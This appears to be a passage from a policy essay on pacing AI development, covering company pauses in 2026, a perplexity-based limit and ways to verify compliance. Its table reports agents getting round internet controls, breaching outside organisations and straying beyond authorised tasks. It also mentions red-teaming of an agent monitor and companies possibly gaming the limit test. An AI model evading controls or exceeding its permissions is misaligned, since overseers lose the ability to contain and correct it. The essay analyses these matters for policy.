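The example assumes that companies would keep buying chips at the same rate. They would probably buy fewer if they couldn't train larger models, though they could use many of the new chips to serve customers. Regulators could also raise the limit in small steps instead of removing it all at once. MIRI's treaty largely avoids the problem by putting the chips themselves under supervision.

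### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. The August entries below come from Reuters, Axios, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and a post by Anthropic. The September entries come from the Press Trust of India, the Associated Press and Reuters.

| When | What the company paused | Why | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI: internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | Astra's possible hacking ability | Release began on 3 September |
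| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The attack on Hugging Face | The pause lasted two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same safety concerns | The run restarted |
| August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Its models' breaches of outside organisations | The pause in training environments lasted several weeks |
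| Late September | OpenAI: all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent that got round internet controls, or earlier probing of government sites; reports differ | No announced end |
| Late September | OpenAI: October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model strayed beyond its authorised tasks in tests | Astra 6.2 came out in November |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | No particular incident | Pretraining due in January; releases wait for better detection of misuse |

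OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident of its additional safeguards. The release of Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, which Mowshowitz mentions, suggests that at least some training has resumed. So do OpenAI's figures for how often its agents completed research tasks in October. But outsiders can't tell whether the pause has ended, because OpenAI may have trained the new models before it began, and the agents may have run on less capable models.

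These cases show that companies can stop work quickly after a specific failure, but not that they can hold back for long. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled by October, despite the pause in August. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic also told investors in its stock-market prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The six-week delay Anthropic announced on 30 November goes further than that statement, and Amodei says the company will extend it if safety progress is too slow.

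### Measuring the pace

An agreement to slow development needs something to measure. Training compute is the easiest to measure because it requires chips and electricity, but a limit on it would weaken as algorithms improve, just as the states' threshold will.

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, in an example from HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm:

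log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens in the test, p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and Σ means adding up the logarithms for all N tokens. A lower score is better. The score describes the base model, which is the model after pretraining, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores on the company's own computer code, and Microsoft has tested a model on the same data.

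| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 2.3 | – |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Unknown, but "transformative" |

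Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a level that none of them will pass until they can monitor AI better, for example with a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning. He thinks AI could produce many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, and that safety research probably wouldn't keep up. But he hasn't specified the level, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

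Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, mostly because OpenAI had taught its models to reason at length. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Comparing companies is difficult too, because they use different training data and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft's score is comparable only because the company uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring prediction per byte of text instead of per token. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether rivals would accept a shared cap.

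Developers normally want their models to score well, but a limit would give companies close to it a reason to make their models look worse. A company could report an earlier version's score, or choose training data that left the model weak on the test. Evaluators would therefore have to run the test themselves and combine the results with benchmarks and compute records.

### Checking that everyone complies

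METR is willing to help with pacing, according to Mowshowitz. Six of its researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October. They are supposed to have employee-level access, but Mowshowitz says companies have not fully kept that promise because they want to protect trade secrets. METR reported in October that, in a separate project, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses.

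Hiring constrains METR more than money does. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months but struggles to find enough researchers, its chief executive told Business Insider (Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*).

China is unlikely to let an American nonprofit work inside its laboratories. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that technical checks could let the two countries pace development without trusting each other, as similar checks did for nuclear weapons. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme in 2023 in which chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would collect records from randomly chosen chips and rerun short parts of the declared training to check whether the results matched.

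Inspectors wouldn't need to check many chips. If a forbidden training run used 5% of the chips in a data centre and inspectors examined 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Inspectors can check only the data centres they know about. A data centre that used as much electricity as a city would be hard to hide, but better algorithms will reduce the size needed. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States build a fully verifiable data centre, fund research on verification and have intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute from outside. A slowdown in 2027 would probably begin before most of this was ready and have to rely on embedded evaluators, electricity records and spying.

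### What a slowdown does to the forecasts

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If every developer halved its pace now, in December 2026, the 25 months to the end of 2028 would bring about 12.5 months of progress at the present pace, roughly what they would otherwise achieve by the end of 2027. On this forecast, the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 would therefore be 35% to 65%. A slowdown much stronger than anything companies have tried would give governments about one more year, and they might still face AGI in 2028.

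Most surveys on when AI will reach general intelligence don't specify what policy respondents should assume. Someone who answers 2035 may think it will be hard to build, or may expect governments to slow it down. An official who cites that answer as a reason not to act could be relying on a forecast that already assumes governments will act.
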